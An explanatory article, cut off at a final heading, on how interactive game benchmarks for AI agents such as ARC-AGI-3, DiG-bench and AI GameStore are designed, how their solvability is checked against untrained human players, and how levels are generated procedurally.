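# Building interactive game benchmarks for AI agents and checking that untrained people can solve them

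## What an interactive game benchmark is

An interactive game benchmark tests an AI system on small, unfamiliar games, often without stating the rules or the goal, and compares its play with that of people who are just as new to them. Three prominent ones came out in 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, 2026) contains 135 abstract puzzle games. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and the PC games shop Steam. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 games made entirely of short strings of text.

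An environment is one complete game with its own rules. Most environments have several levels, each with its own starting position and winning condition. The agent is the AI system that plays the game. It consists of a model and its harness, which is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its actions, and manages its memory and tools.

The game shows an observation, such as a picture of a board or a line of text. The agent picks one of the available actions, and the game changes its state and shows a new observation. This loop repeats until the agent wins the level or hits a limit. DiG-bench limits the number of steps. A player who runs out loses a life, and the game ends when no lives are left. AI GameStore limits playing time to two minutes. Its games run in real time, and language models answer too slowly to keep up, so the harness pauses the game every second, collects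 the model's next moves and then resumes the game.

DiG-bench's games are partially observable Markov decision processes. At step t the game is in state sₜ. The player sees only an observation oₜ = O(sₜ) and chooses an action aₜ, and the game moves to state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). If the game involves chance, T gives probabilities for the possible next states instead of a single next state. At the start, the player doesn't know O, T, or which states count as a win. In some of the games, different states produce the same observation, so the player has to use the history of play to work out what the current screen leaves out.

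A conventional benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers, as in the foundation's two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. All the evidence is there from the start, and a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. In a game, the player has to produce the evidence, because each action determines what the player sees next, and a bad action can ruin the level. Fixed examples cannot measure how well an agent chooses what to try next, though Battleday and colleagues grant that they isolate the finding of rules cleanly. Game results are somewhat harder to compare, because two players of the same game may see different things from the second move on.

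### One level, step by step

P-21 is one of the 21 DiG-bench games that anyone can play. Text characters on the screen stand for objects, and each action is also a single character. Battleday and colleagues describe a player who learned, while winning Levels 1 and 2, that holding an "n" and activating it with the action "." builds a bridge.

Level 3 contains a triple barrier, "vvv". The player builds a bridge as before, but it is too short. The rule from Level 2 still holds but is incomplete, and there are no instructions for the missing part.

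So the player enters creative mode, a sandbox that many of the games offer, where steps do not count towards the level's limit. The sandbox usually starts from a different position than the level, so players cannot work out a solution there and copy it across. In the sandbox, the player discovers that a bridge made while standing on a "~" is three times as long. Back in the level, no sequence of moves wins from the position the player has reached, so the player waits out the remaining steps to force a restart. On the second try, the player carries the "~" to the barrier, activates the "n" while standing on the "~", crosses the triple-length bridge and reaches the goal, "g".

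In this example, exploring means creating a situation to see what it reveals, even though it brings the goal no closer. Inferring the rules means replacing "n builds a bridge" with a better rule, in which the bridge's length depends on where the player stands. Planning means using that rule to work out that the "~" has to be at the barrier before the bridge goes up. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test the same skills plus goal-setting, which the player also needs here because nobody tells them that the goal is to reach "g".

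Battleday and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty lies in finding out the rules. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games under normal conditions. It beat 69 when given a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on tactics. At least for this model, most of the difficulty was in working out the rules and how to win, rather than in playing the game once it knew them.

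The restart on Level 3 is still part of the player's first attempt. A first attempt is a player's only scored play of an environment they have never seen before, including any level restarts. Battleday and colleagues count a human play as a first attempt only if the person had taken no steps in that game before. ARC Prize justified such a rule in August 2025, after trying out early ARC-AGI-3 games, by saying that comparing first runs measures how efficiently a player learns, whereas later runs would bring in memorisation. The people in these comparisons are untrained players, meaning that they have had no practice on the benchmark's games and no instruction in solving them, though they bring ordinary knowledge and any experience of games they already have.

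### Three ways of making the games

Researchers use the word "generated" for quite different processes, so readers can easily misunderstand where the games come from. For example, Ying and colleagues describe their method as procedural generation, although a language model writes their games.

In its older, narrower sense, procedural generation means making game content, usually levels, with a program instead of designing each piece by hand. The programmer fixes the rules of the game once and writes an algorithm that can lay out as many levels as anyone wants. For example, in CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character always starts on the far left, a coin always lies on the far right, and the algorithm puts obstacles between them. A number called the seed fixes the algorithm's random choices, so the same seed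 always gives the same level.

Designing a game by hand means that people invent the rules and lay out the levels. When a language model generates a whole game, it writes all the code, including the rules.

A new CoinRun level changes the obstacles but keeps the same rules, so a person can discover those rules only once, however many unplayed levels remain. A benchmark that tests whether players can discover rules therefore needs a supply of new games.

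A team of game designers built each environment in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Software checks the environments for bugs and for levels that random play can win.

Human experts likewise made DiG-bench's games by hand. They keep 49 of the 70 private, for evaluation.

For AI GameStore, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code of each game from a description of an existing one, then corrected it in response to automatic tests and comments from human players. Producing a finished game took about 30 minutes on average.

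### Three meanings of "solvable"

Builders of benchmarks like to state that their games are solvable, and they can mean at least three things by it.

A level is winnable in principle if some sequence of actions leads from the starting position to a win. A program can sometimes show this by searching. The ARC-AGI-3 team's software, for example, maps the states that a player can reach from the start of a level and marks those that complete it. Builders who generate levels by algorithm may not guarantee that every level is winnable. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) believe, but do not guarantee, that more than 99% of the levels in each of their games are solvable. A winnable level can still be hopeless for someone who doesn't know the rules. If a door opens only to a twelve-digit code and the game gives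 no clue to it, a search program with access to the game's source code might find the way through, but a person wouldn't.

It is a stronger claim that some person has won. At least one person beat each DiG-bench game on a first attempt. Battleday and colleagues argue that this suggests the games don't require excessive computation or information that a player can't get. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had about ten members of the public try each environment, and considered only environments that at least two of them completed.

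Neither result means that most people win. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public environments, and its figures add up to 145 complete wins, or 42%. All ten people who played the environment r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. More than half of the players won in only six of the 25 environments. The launch announcement's phrase "Humans score 100%" is true only in the sense that every environment had human winners.

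If most people win a level, then somebody has won it, and it is winnable in principle. But a winning path found by a search program is no evidence that people can win the level. Ying and colleagues compare models with people without relying on any of these claims, because their games award points. They set the median human score in each game to 100 and express a model's score relative to that.

### From Atari to ARC-AGI-3

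Researchers wanted tests of general game playing well before language models existed. The International General Game Playing Competition began in 2005. Its entrants were programs that had to play a wide variety of games "given only the descriptions of the game rules" (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013, *The International General Game Playing Competition*). The games could be new to a program, but it didn't have to work out the rules for itself.

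*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) dropped the rule descriptions and connected AI agents to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The agent received the screen image and responded with one of 18 joystick actions. Other people had designed the games for human players, which protected the test from the experimenters' own bias. The paper also compared the agents with a beginner who had never played Atari games, whose scores were averaged over five plays. But the learning agents first had 5,000 training plays of up to five minutes on each game, or up to about 400 hours, so the comparison is weak evidence of how agents and people perform when both are new to a game. In 2015, a learning algorithm called Deep Q-Networks reached human-level control in a large fraction of the Atari games, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

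The General Video Game AI competition, first held in 2014, came closer to the present design. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, explain that its organisers wanted to prevent entrants from tailoring a program to a particular game. They therefore tested every entry on games its makers had not seen, which required a new set of games for each event. The agents did not see the rules either, but in the original version they could copy the game and simulate the effects of their moves before committing to one. A 2017 version removed this ability and gave each agent five minutes to learn the first three levels of a game before testing it on the other two. In 2016 the organisers also opened a contest for programs that generate levels, and in 2017 they opened one for programs that generate rules, which nobody entered.

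Meanwhile, researchers had begun to doubt the fixed Atari games. The console has no system clock to seed random numbers, so its games are deterministic and an agent can do well by memorising what happens. Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) responded with *Obstacle Tower*, a three-dimensional game that generates its floors, including the keys, puzzles and locked doors, from a seed. They recommended training agents on 100 seeds and testing them on five others. CoinRun had appeared two months earlier, in December 2018, and became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues released in December 2019 and presented at a conference in 2020. These benchmarks tested whether an agent's skill carries over to new levels of a game it has trained on for a long time.

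The ARC series began with static puzzles and added games later. Each puzzle in the 2019 original required finding a new rule, and ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was also static. That summer, ARC Prize opened a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with a handful of games and a 30-day competition. On a web page from the preview period, *ARC-AGI-3*, it argued that static tests cannot capture exploration, memory or the choice of goals, all of which unfold over time, and criticized the earlier Atari work for ignoring efficiency and lacking a truly hidden test set. When the full benchmark launched on 25 March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% by September with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between turns.

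## Specifying what the player sees, may do and is told

Before coding a game, its designer has to decide what the player will see, which actions to offer, and how much of the rules and the goal to reveal. These choices affect what a failure means. If an agent loses a fast-moving game after being given only images and no instructions, the cause could be poor vision, slow answers or a failure to work out the rules. ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench try to rule out some of these causes, but not the same ones.

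### Text, grid or picture

Each ARC-AGI-3 screen, called a frame, is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After an action, the game may return several frames in a row to animate a movement. People see each frame as a coloured picture, but agents receive it as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, as specified in *Game Schema*, part of ARC Prize's documentation for the benchmark.

DiG-bench's observations are short strings, usually a single line. A few games add a line for an inventory or a cursor, but none stack lines to draw a large grid. Battleday and colleagues chose strings because text is the natural medium of language models, so a model's loss can't be blamed on poor image recognition. Strings are also compact, and the record of a whole game usually fits in a model's context window. But puzzles about symmetry or enclosed spaces are hard to express in one line, and people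 can't use their ability to spot shapes by sight.

Full-colour game screens, as in AI GameStore, are closest to what people normally play, but tiny visual details can decide the result. In one case from *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), an AI agent missed a small or faint control that a person could see and use, and wrongly concluded that the game couldn't start.

An image of a game frame can use fewer tokens (the units in which a model processes its input) than a number grid. According to *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one ARC-AGI-3 frame takes roughly 4,000 tokens as a number grid and about 308 as a 512 by 512 pixel image.

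### Is perception what holds models back?

Battleday and colleagues argue that ARC-AGI-3 mixes rule discovery with visual perception. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues make a similar objection to the older, static ARC puzzles. They suspect that models do worse than people on those puzzles mainly because of poor perception.

Battleday and colleagues rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 environments as text games to see how much of the games' difficulty is visual. Gemini 3.1 Pro won every level. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the same model scored 0.40% on a held-back set of the original games.

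The contrast is large, but the translation changed more than the format. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that they could not copy the games exactly, because some of the original puzzle logic is spatial, so the text versions may be easier puzzles. The step counts also come from the best human play and the best model run on each game. And the DiG-bench harness lets a model keep its private reasoning between turns, which ARC Prize's official harness did not. That difference matters a great deal, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long histories. The five games show that Gemini can discover rules of roughly this kind when it doesn't have to read a grid, but they don't show how much of its trouble with the originals came from the grid.

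In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation draws the opposite conclusion from its own tests. On a variant of the environment TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. The foundation infers that neither perception of the frames nor their format is the limiting factor, because a model with the right strategy can win through the existing interface.

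The Duke harness lets the model write Python code that searches and transforms its record of earlier frames, so the model may be using code to interpret some of what it sees. The result shows that the number grids contain what a player needs to win, but not that a model can read them well unaided. On another environment, BP35, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness, which is consistent with either side's view.

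Han and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the format but not the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 13.33 out of 100 on the 25 public environments, using number grids and the official harness. When they replaced the grids with images, the score rose to 47.32. It reached 99.00 after they also allowed more time and actions and added a continuous conversation, notes, and tools for re-examining earlier frames and reading exact pixel values.

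With this full harness, going back to number grids barely changed the score, although the model used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. Drawing the same games in three dimensions lowered the score to 84.12. The format therefore has a large effect on a model with few tools, but much less on one that can go back and check what it saw. However, the models came out after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data.

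Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. On the first level of the environment ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it received numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when it received an image. This was a single trial on one easy level. On a harder level, the model won only after Banwait briefed it on the objects, but the briefing also explained the game's mechanics, so it helped with the rules as well as with perception.

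There is also evidence that models can see what happened and still not understand it. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used AI coding tools to examine 160 replays and reasoning traces, then checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was noticing an action's effect without turning it into a useful rule. In the environment cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by step 4 that one key rotates a container, and by step 6 it had seen another key dip the container in paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it to reproduce the target pattern.

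Neither side's strong claim holds up. Number grids did handicap models without tools, but better images alone did not bring GPT-5.6 Sol close to a full score. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so the dispute now matters mostly for interpreting older results and weaker models.

### Turns, clocks and buttons

ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts. The foundation wanted to test reasoning, and this design doesn't reward quick reflexes. It also doesn't matter how long a model takes to answer.

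Real-time games can test timing, which is a large part of many games people play and which a turn-based benchmark can't measure. AI GameStore includes real-time games but pauses them for the model, giving it time to think that a person playing without pauses doesn't have. The cause of a failure in a real-time game can also be unclear. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* describes an agent that understood the objective and made sensible attempts to jump, but could not tell whether it kept failing because the game allowed too little time or because its own responses came too late.

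For its controls, each ARC-AGI-3 environment uses some or all of the following, as listed in ARC Prize's *Actions*:

- four keys that correspond to up, down, left and right, though their effect varies by game
- a fifth key whose function depends on the game, such as selecting, rotating or attaching something
- undo
- a click on one cell, given by two coordinates from 0 to 63

A separate reset command restarts the level or game. Thinking, using tools and other operations inside the agent don't count as actions.

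With so few controls, players can spend their effort on the logic of the game. DiG-bench follows the same approach, and most of its games have fewer than ten possible actions. A larger set would be closer to ordinary software, but players might then lose because they struggle with the controls. With a small set, however, an agent can try everything. ARC Prize found in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) that random search could get through some of its early games.

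The click action adds 4,096 possible actions, one for each cell of the 64 by 64 grid. The interface shows whether clicking is available, but not which cells respond. StochasticGoose, the agent that won the preview competition, made nearly 350 useless clicks in the game vc33 before it learned where clicking had an effect. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and had no reasoning language model.

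ARC Prize decided to show the available actions after many people in the preview were unsure which ones were valid. It also added undo, which only some games support, because players wanted a simple way to step back. Both changes make it less likely that someone fails because of the interface, without revealing what an action does.

### Rules and goals, told or hidden

A designer who wants to test planning can tell players the rules, as the General Game Playing competition did. To test whether players can discover the rules, the designer has to hide them, but then a player may lose either because they didn't work out the rules or because they didn't use them well.

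The DiG-bench run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rules helps to separate these possibilities. The model won 69 games with the rules and 18 without them. In the one game it still lost, it won seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without them.

The descriptions covered both the mechanics and the winning condition, so the test doesn't show which was harder to find. The descriptions may also have helped indirectly by keeping Gemini's record of the game shorter, since a player who already knows the rules has less need for long experiments. Battleday and colleagues had the impression that Gemini played worse as that record grew.

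DiG-bench's sandbox, called creative mode, exists for those experiments. In the games that have it, the player enters and leaves with the action "/". The sandbox has the same rules as the main game or similar ones, and its own large step limit. Battleday and colleagues don't score how few steps a player takes, because they want to leave room for experiments, whereas every exploratory action in ARC-AGI-3 counts towards the total. Gemini almost stopped using creative mode when it had the rules, as one would expect if players use it mainly for discovery.

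Players need some instructions even when the rules are hidden. DiG-bench tells people and agents that the game has levels, lives and limited steps, and that reaching certain states advances them while others may lose them a life, but not which states these are. It also advises human players to take their time and use pen and paper. ARC-AGI-3's standard prompt for models is much shorter. It begins ["You are playing a game. Your goal is to win"] and otherwise explains only how to reply. Its environments go by four-character codes such as ls20, because their longer working names might give away the goal or the mechanics.

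Hiding the goal lets ARC-AGI-3 test goal-setting, but it also means that a player who understands how everything moves can still lose by pursuing the wrong goal. In the game cn04, for instance, the player has to move and rotate pieces so that their connectors pair up. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 worked out how to rotate and place a piece, but then spent its effort on making whole shapes overlap. A designer could find out how much hidden goals contribute to a benchmark's difficulty by running some games with only the mechanics explained and others with only the goal explained.

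### Levels that teach without words

Players get no instructions, so they have to learn the game from its levels. The foundation requires at least six levels per environment, and the 25 public environments have six to ten each, according to *Schema* (2026). The first level is intentionally easy for both people and AI, and shows the basic way to interact with the game. The foundation accepts that random play may occasionally win it.

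Each environment must contain several mechanics, and the designers reject games that take one mechanic and make it bigger or harder. They want the difficulty to come from combining what the player has learned. In ls20, the player has to find a way through a map and bring a matching symbol to a target, after first putting the symbol through various transformations. This requires knowing both how to move and how to change the symbol. The foundation also wants people to be able to finish an environment in about 20 minutes, and most take only a few.

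A player can win an easy first level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with the wrong theory that a click teleports the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, and ARC Prize found that the model kept this theory and never recovered. Designers can reduce the problem by making sure that the most likely wrong theory fails on the first level, when it is still easy to correct.

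### What players already know

ARC-AGI-3's designers try to restrict the knowledge that helps a player to what they call Core Knowledge priors. A prior here is something a player knows or assumes before the game starts. The term Core Knowledge comes from the developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who study the basic understanding of the world that people have from early in life. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four kinds:

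- **Objects:** things hold together and persist, and they can move, collide or hide one another.
- **Geometry and topology:** shapes can be symmetrical or rotated, areas can be connected, and something can be inside or outside something else.
- **Simple physics:** things fall, keep moving and bounce.
- **Agents:** some objects act with intent and pursue goals.

The environments contain no letters or numbers, no recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". This is meant to keep the test from depending on a player's language, culture or schooling.

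In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge matters. They built a browser game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed the graphics or the controls but kept the underlying structure and shortest solution the same. For each version they recruited 120 new people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

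| Version | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Whole screen turned sideways, so that things fall sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
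| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Textured space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among many dummy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues to objects removed | 20 minutes |

In the original version, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. People had been working out the goal from the pictures, so leaving it out of the instructions had not hidden it.

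The last version was so unpleasant that many people quit, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, if the people who quit were doing worst. The researchers also trained a learning program with no knowledge of the world on simpler versions of the game, to check that the new graphics weren't just harder to look at. Removing the meanings, the visible objects or the clues about where to walk made no significant difference to the program's performance. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to the way its neural network processes images.

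This makes it hard to believe that a game can require no prior knowledge. Even in the 20-minute version, people could still rely on gravity and the arrow keys. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. A game that made all prior knowledge useless would be nearly unplayable for people, so there would be little point in using them as a baseline.

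A designer can still choose which knowledge to allow. ARC-AGI-3 removes knowledge of what familiar things are for, such as keys, but keeps the idea that the world consists of distinct objects. In the 2018 game, removing the first kind of knowledge raised the average time from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, and removing the second as well raised it to 7.7 minutes. ARC-AGI-3 seems to draw the line in a sensible place, because people can still explore efficiently without recognising anything on the screen.

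The first level of ls20, however, uses two conventions familiar to anyone who plays video games: a bar that shrinks as the player moves and a row of squares that stands for lives. Banwait wrote a program that uses such conventions to guess what each object does. On 23 other environments, its guesses from a single frame were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the type of guess. So the conventions are not a reliable guide, at least when a program applies them mechanically, but experienced players may still have an advantage.

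DiG-bench, by contrast, avoids visual puzzles but allows language. In the public game P-20, the meaning of each word is a clue to how the brackets operate on it. Another game, P-13, uses Knights and Knaves, the truth-tellers and liars of a well-known type of logic puzzle. The player must discover that Knaves tell the truth when Knights outnumber them. Knowing the classic puzzle helps with the vocabulary but leads the player to expect that Knaves always lie.

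Familiar knowledge can mislead people and models alike. In another small game by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. The models in ARC Prize's replays kept mistaking new environments for old games such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. One model mistook ls20 for Breakout and wasted its actions as a result.

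### Testing whether a game is new

ARC-AGI-3's designers therefore want every environment to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the benchmark. They have a practical test for comparing two environments, A and B. Suppose that one program solves A, another solves B, and a third solves both. If the third program is at least 50% shorter than the first two put together, the environments are probably too similar. Writing L for the length of a program, the pair fails if

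L(A and B) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B)).

For example, if the separate solutions have 400 and 600 lines, a joint solution of 500 lines or fewer counts against the pair. The idea is that two games with the same underlying logic can share most of their solution, however different they look.

The threshold is fairly lenient. A joint program of 700 lines would pass, even though it saves 300 lines by reusing code. The result also depends on who writes the programs, because there is no general method for finding the shortest one. A clumsy joint program can make two similar games look distinct. The test also compares only solutions, so a player may still mistake a new game for one that looks similar.

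It does catch the case where only the layout changes. A program that can play CoinRun in general can play any two of its levels, so the joint solution isn't longer than either separate solution, and the pair fails.

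## Generating levels by algorithm

An ordinary level generator makes levels for a game whose rules a person has already written. The designer can generate as many levels as needed and control how they differ.

### From a seed to a playable level

Take a small maze game in which the player has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* describes a standard game of this kind in four sizes, from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16 cells. It tells the agent to use the key, so it doesn't test whether the agent can discover the rules. The same non-profit's beginners' guide, *Tutorial on Creating Environments*, places a locked door with one line of code and a key with another, both at fixed positions. A generator replaces such fixed positions with random ones. For a maze of 3 by 3 cells, it could work as follows:

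1. The designer chooses the parameters, here the size of the grid, one key and one door.
2. The program draws a seed.
3. It places the terrain. It starts with a wall between every two neighbouring cells and goes through the walls in random order, removing a wall only if no route yet connects the cells on either side. This method, called Kruskal's algorithm, produces a perfect maze, in which exactly one route connects any two cells.
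4. It puts the door in one of the eight openings, and the start, key and goal in three different cells.
5. It tests two constraints: the door must separate the start from the goal, and the key must be on the start's side.
6. If the level fails, the program either rejects it and draws another, or repairs it.

In the maze below, S is the start, K the key, D the door and G the goal. Suppose the program first puts the key in the cell to the left of the goal. The key is then behind the door it opens, so nobody can win. The program repairs the level by moving the key to the bottom left corner. The player can now reach the key in four moves and the goal in another four.

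```
+---+---+---+
| S         |
+---+   +---+
|           |
+   +-D-+---+
| K |     G |
+---+---+---+
```

### How many levels a few parameters allow

A grid of 3 by 3 cells has 192 perfect mazes, according to *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each maze has eight openings where the door can go and 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to place the start, key and goal. That makes 192 × 8 × 504 = 774,144 candidate levels.

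Most of them fail the constraints. Suppose the door divides the maze into parts of a and 9 − a cells. The start and goal can be on opposite sides of the door in 2a(9 − a) ways, and the key can go in any of the other seven cells. Exactly half of these levels are winnable, because swapping the start and the goal turns every winnable one into an unwinnable one and vice versa. The number of valid placements is therefore

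7a(9 − a).

In the maze above, the door separates seven cells from two, so 98 of the 504 placements are valid. Another 98 are unwinnable, and in the remaining 308 the player can reach the goal without opening the door.

Across all the mazes and doors, 139,664 candidates (18%) are valid. Another 18% are unwinnable, and 64% can be won without the key. A generator that checked only whether a level was winnable would also accept this last group, and players could win those levels without learning what the key does.

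A 5 by 5 grid has 557,568,000 perfect mazes, each with at least 13,248 valid placements, which makes more than 7 trillion levels. CoinRun's generator has 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion. A generator with that many seeds could produce less than 0.1% of these levels.

But many of these levels are very similar. If rotations and mirror images count as the same level, there are only about 17,500 distinct small levels, not 139,664. The same strategy also wins every level: go to the key, then the door, then the goal. The levels do differ in difficulty, since the shortest solution takes from two to 15 moves. A designer who wants levels of similar length can add a constraint on the number of moves in the shortest solution.

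### Procgen and the number of training levels

Procgen is the best-known benchmark of this kind. People wrote the rules of its 16 games, which include platform games, shooters, mazes and variations on Pac-Man and Frogger. Algorithms vary the layout, the graphics, where objects are placed and when enemies appear.

The generators are often designed to make a level winnable as they build it, instead of testing it afterwards. Climber's generator adds platforms one at a time, each within reach of the last, and leaves out enemies that would make the level unwinnable. Jumper's generator makes caves from a maze-like pattern, then roughens long vertical walls so that the character has ledges to jump from. Heist hides a gem behind coloured locks in a maze, and its generator restricts where the locks and keys can go, much as in the example above.

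Cobbe and colleagues used these games to find out how many levels an agent must practise on before it can play new ones. For each game, they made training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They trained agents on each set for 200 million steps with a standard reinforcement learning method, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They then tested the agents on new levels. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's scores on training levels and on new levels. A large gap means that the agent has learned things that work only on its training levels.

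In almost all the games, agents trained on small sets of levels had large gaps, and closing them took as many as 10,000 levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives exact figures for an earlier version of CoinRun and for RandomMazes, a game in which the agent sees only the part of the maze around it. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents won.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
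|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |

In CoinRun, the gap between agents' success rates on training levels and new levels fell from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to 0.3 with 16,000. In RandomMazes, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels, so enough levels for one game may be far too few for another. The number needed also depends on the agent. CoinRun agents with a smaller neural network won only 87.6% of new levels after training on 16,000.

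Training agents on more levels sometimes improved their scores even on the training levels, although there was more to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues think a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which agents learn skills on some levels that help them on others.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. The agent always began on the first level and moved to the next only after winning. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the 20th. When the researchers tested them on levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

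Because the full experiment takes a lot of computation, Cobbe and colleagues recommend a standard test with 500 training levels per game, or 200 on the easy setting. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps in all 16 games for standard methods. The organisers of a 2020 competition tested entries on four additional games they had kept back, as well as on new levels, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

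### Describing levels in a small language

Designers can also write a short description of a level and leave the details to an existing generator. Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *MiniHack the Planet*, adapted the language that the developers of NetHack, an old and notoriously difficult dungeon game, use to describe its levels. The designer specifies what has to be the same every time, and the software fills in the rest at random:

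- `MAZEWALK` fills an area with a random maze.
- `RANDOM_CORRIDORS` connects all the rooms.
- `MONSTER: random, random` puts a random monster in a random place.
- A prefix of `[10%]` makes the statement that follows apply to only one level in ten, on average.

One of the published examples takes about eight lines. It picks lava, water or ice, draws two rivers of it across a 10 by 10 grid, adds two monsters, turns 5% of the floor into trees and puts a staircase somewhere. If the rivers are lava, the code doesn't guarantee a safe route to the staircase. A longer example avoids this kind of problem by scattering trees and clouds over a room and then clearing a winding path between each pair of opposite corners, so that the player can get from any corner to any other.

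Designers can make such tasks harder in small steps. In KeyRoom, a MiniHack task much like the maze game above, all the learning agents that Samvelyan and colleagues tested solved the version with a 5 by 5 room, but none solved the 15 by 15 version. In another task, with four connected rooms, the agents still made progress when the researchers added monsters, but not when they added locked doors or replaced the walls with lava.

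MiniHack can draw on more than 580 types of monster and 450 items, all with rules that NetHack already defines. This makes rich levels easy to produce, but it's a drawback when testing whether players can discover rules for themselves. NetHack has a large public wiki, and a person or model that already knows the game doesn't have to find out what a wand of death does.

PuzzleScript, a language that the game designer Stephen Lavelle published in 2013, describes the rules as well. A single text file contains the objects, the rules, the winning conditions and the starting layout of each level. For example, this rule covers the main mechanic of Sokoban, a classic game about pushing crates:

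`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

When the player moves towards an adjacent crate, the crate moves in the same direction. A winning condition can be as simple as "All Crate on Target".

*PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) made these games available to AI agents. The researchers collected more than 26,000 files that people had saved or shared, and keeping only the latest version of each game left more than 8,000 games. PuzzleJAX runs these existing games and doesn't generate levels. It is generally about ten times faster than the original engine, which helps when a search program or learning agent has to try huge numbers of moves. To check that the games still behave the same way, the researchers found solutions in the original engine and replayed them in the PuzzleJAX versions.

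On 15 selected games, simple search did surprisingly well compared with learning agents and language models, completely solving about half the games. The language models did poorly, but they had no record of their earlier moves and couldn't undo a mistake. They were also given the rules, so the experiment didn't test whether they could discover them. Earle and colleagues note that the results need updating with newer models.

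A level generator could keep the rules of a PuzzleScript game and create new starting layouts. Changing the rules would produce a new game, and designing a good one is much harder.

### Mazes for finding the cause of a failure

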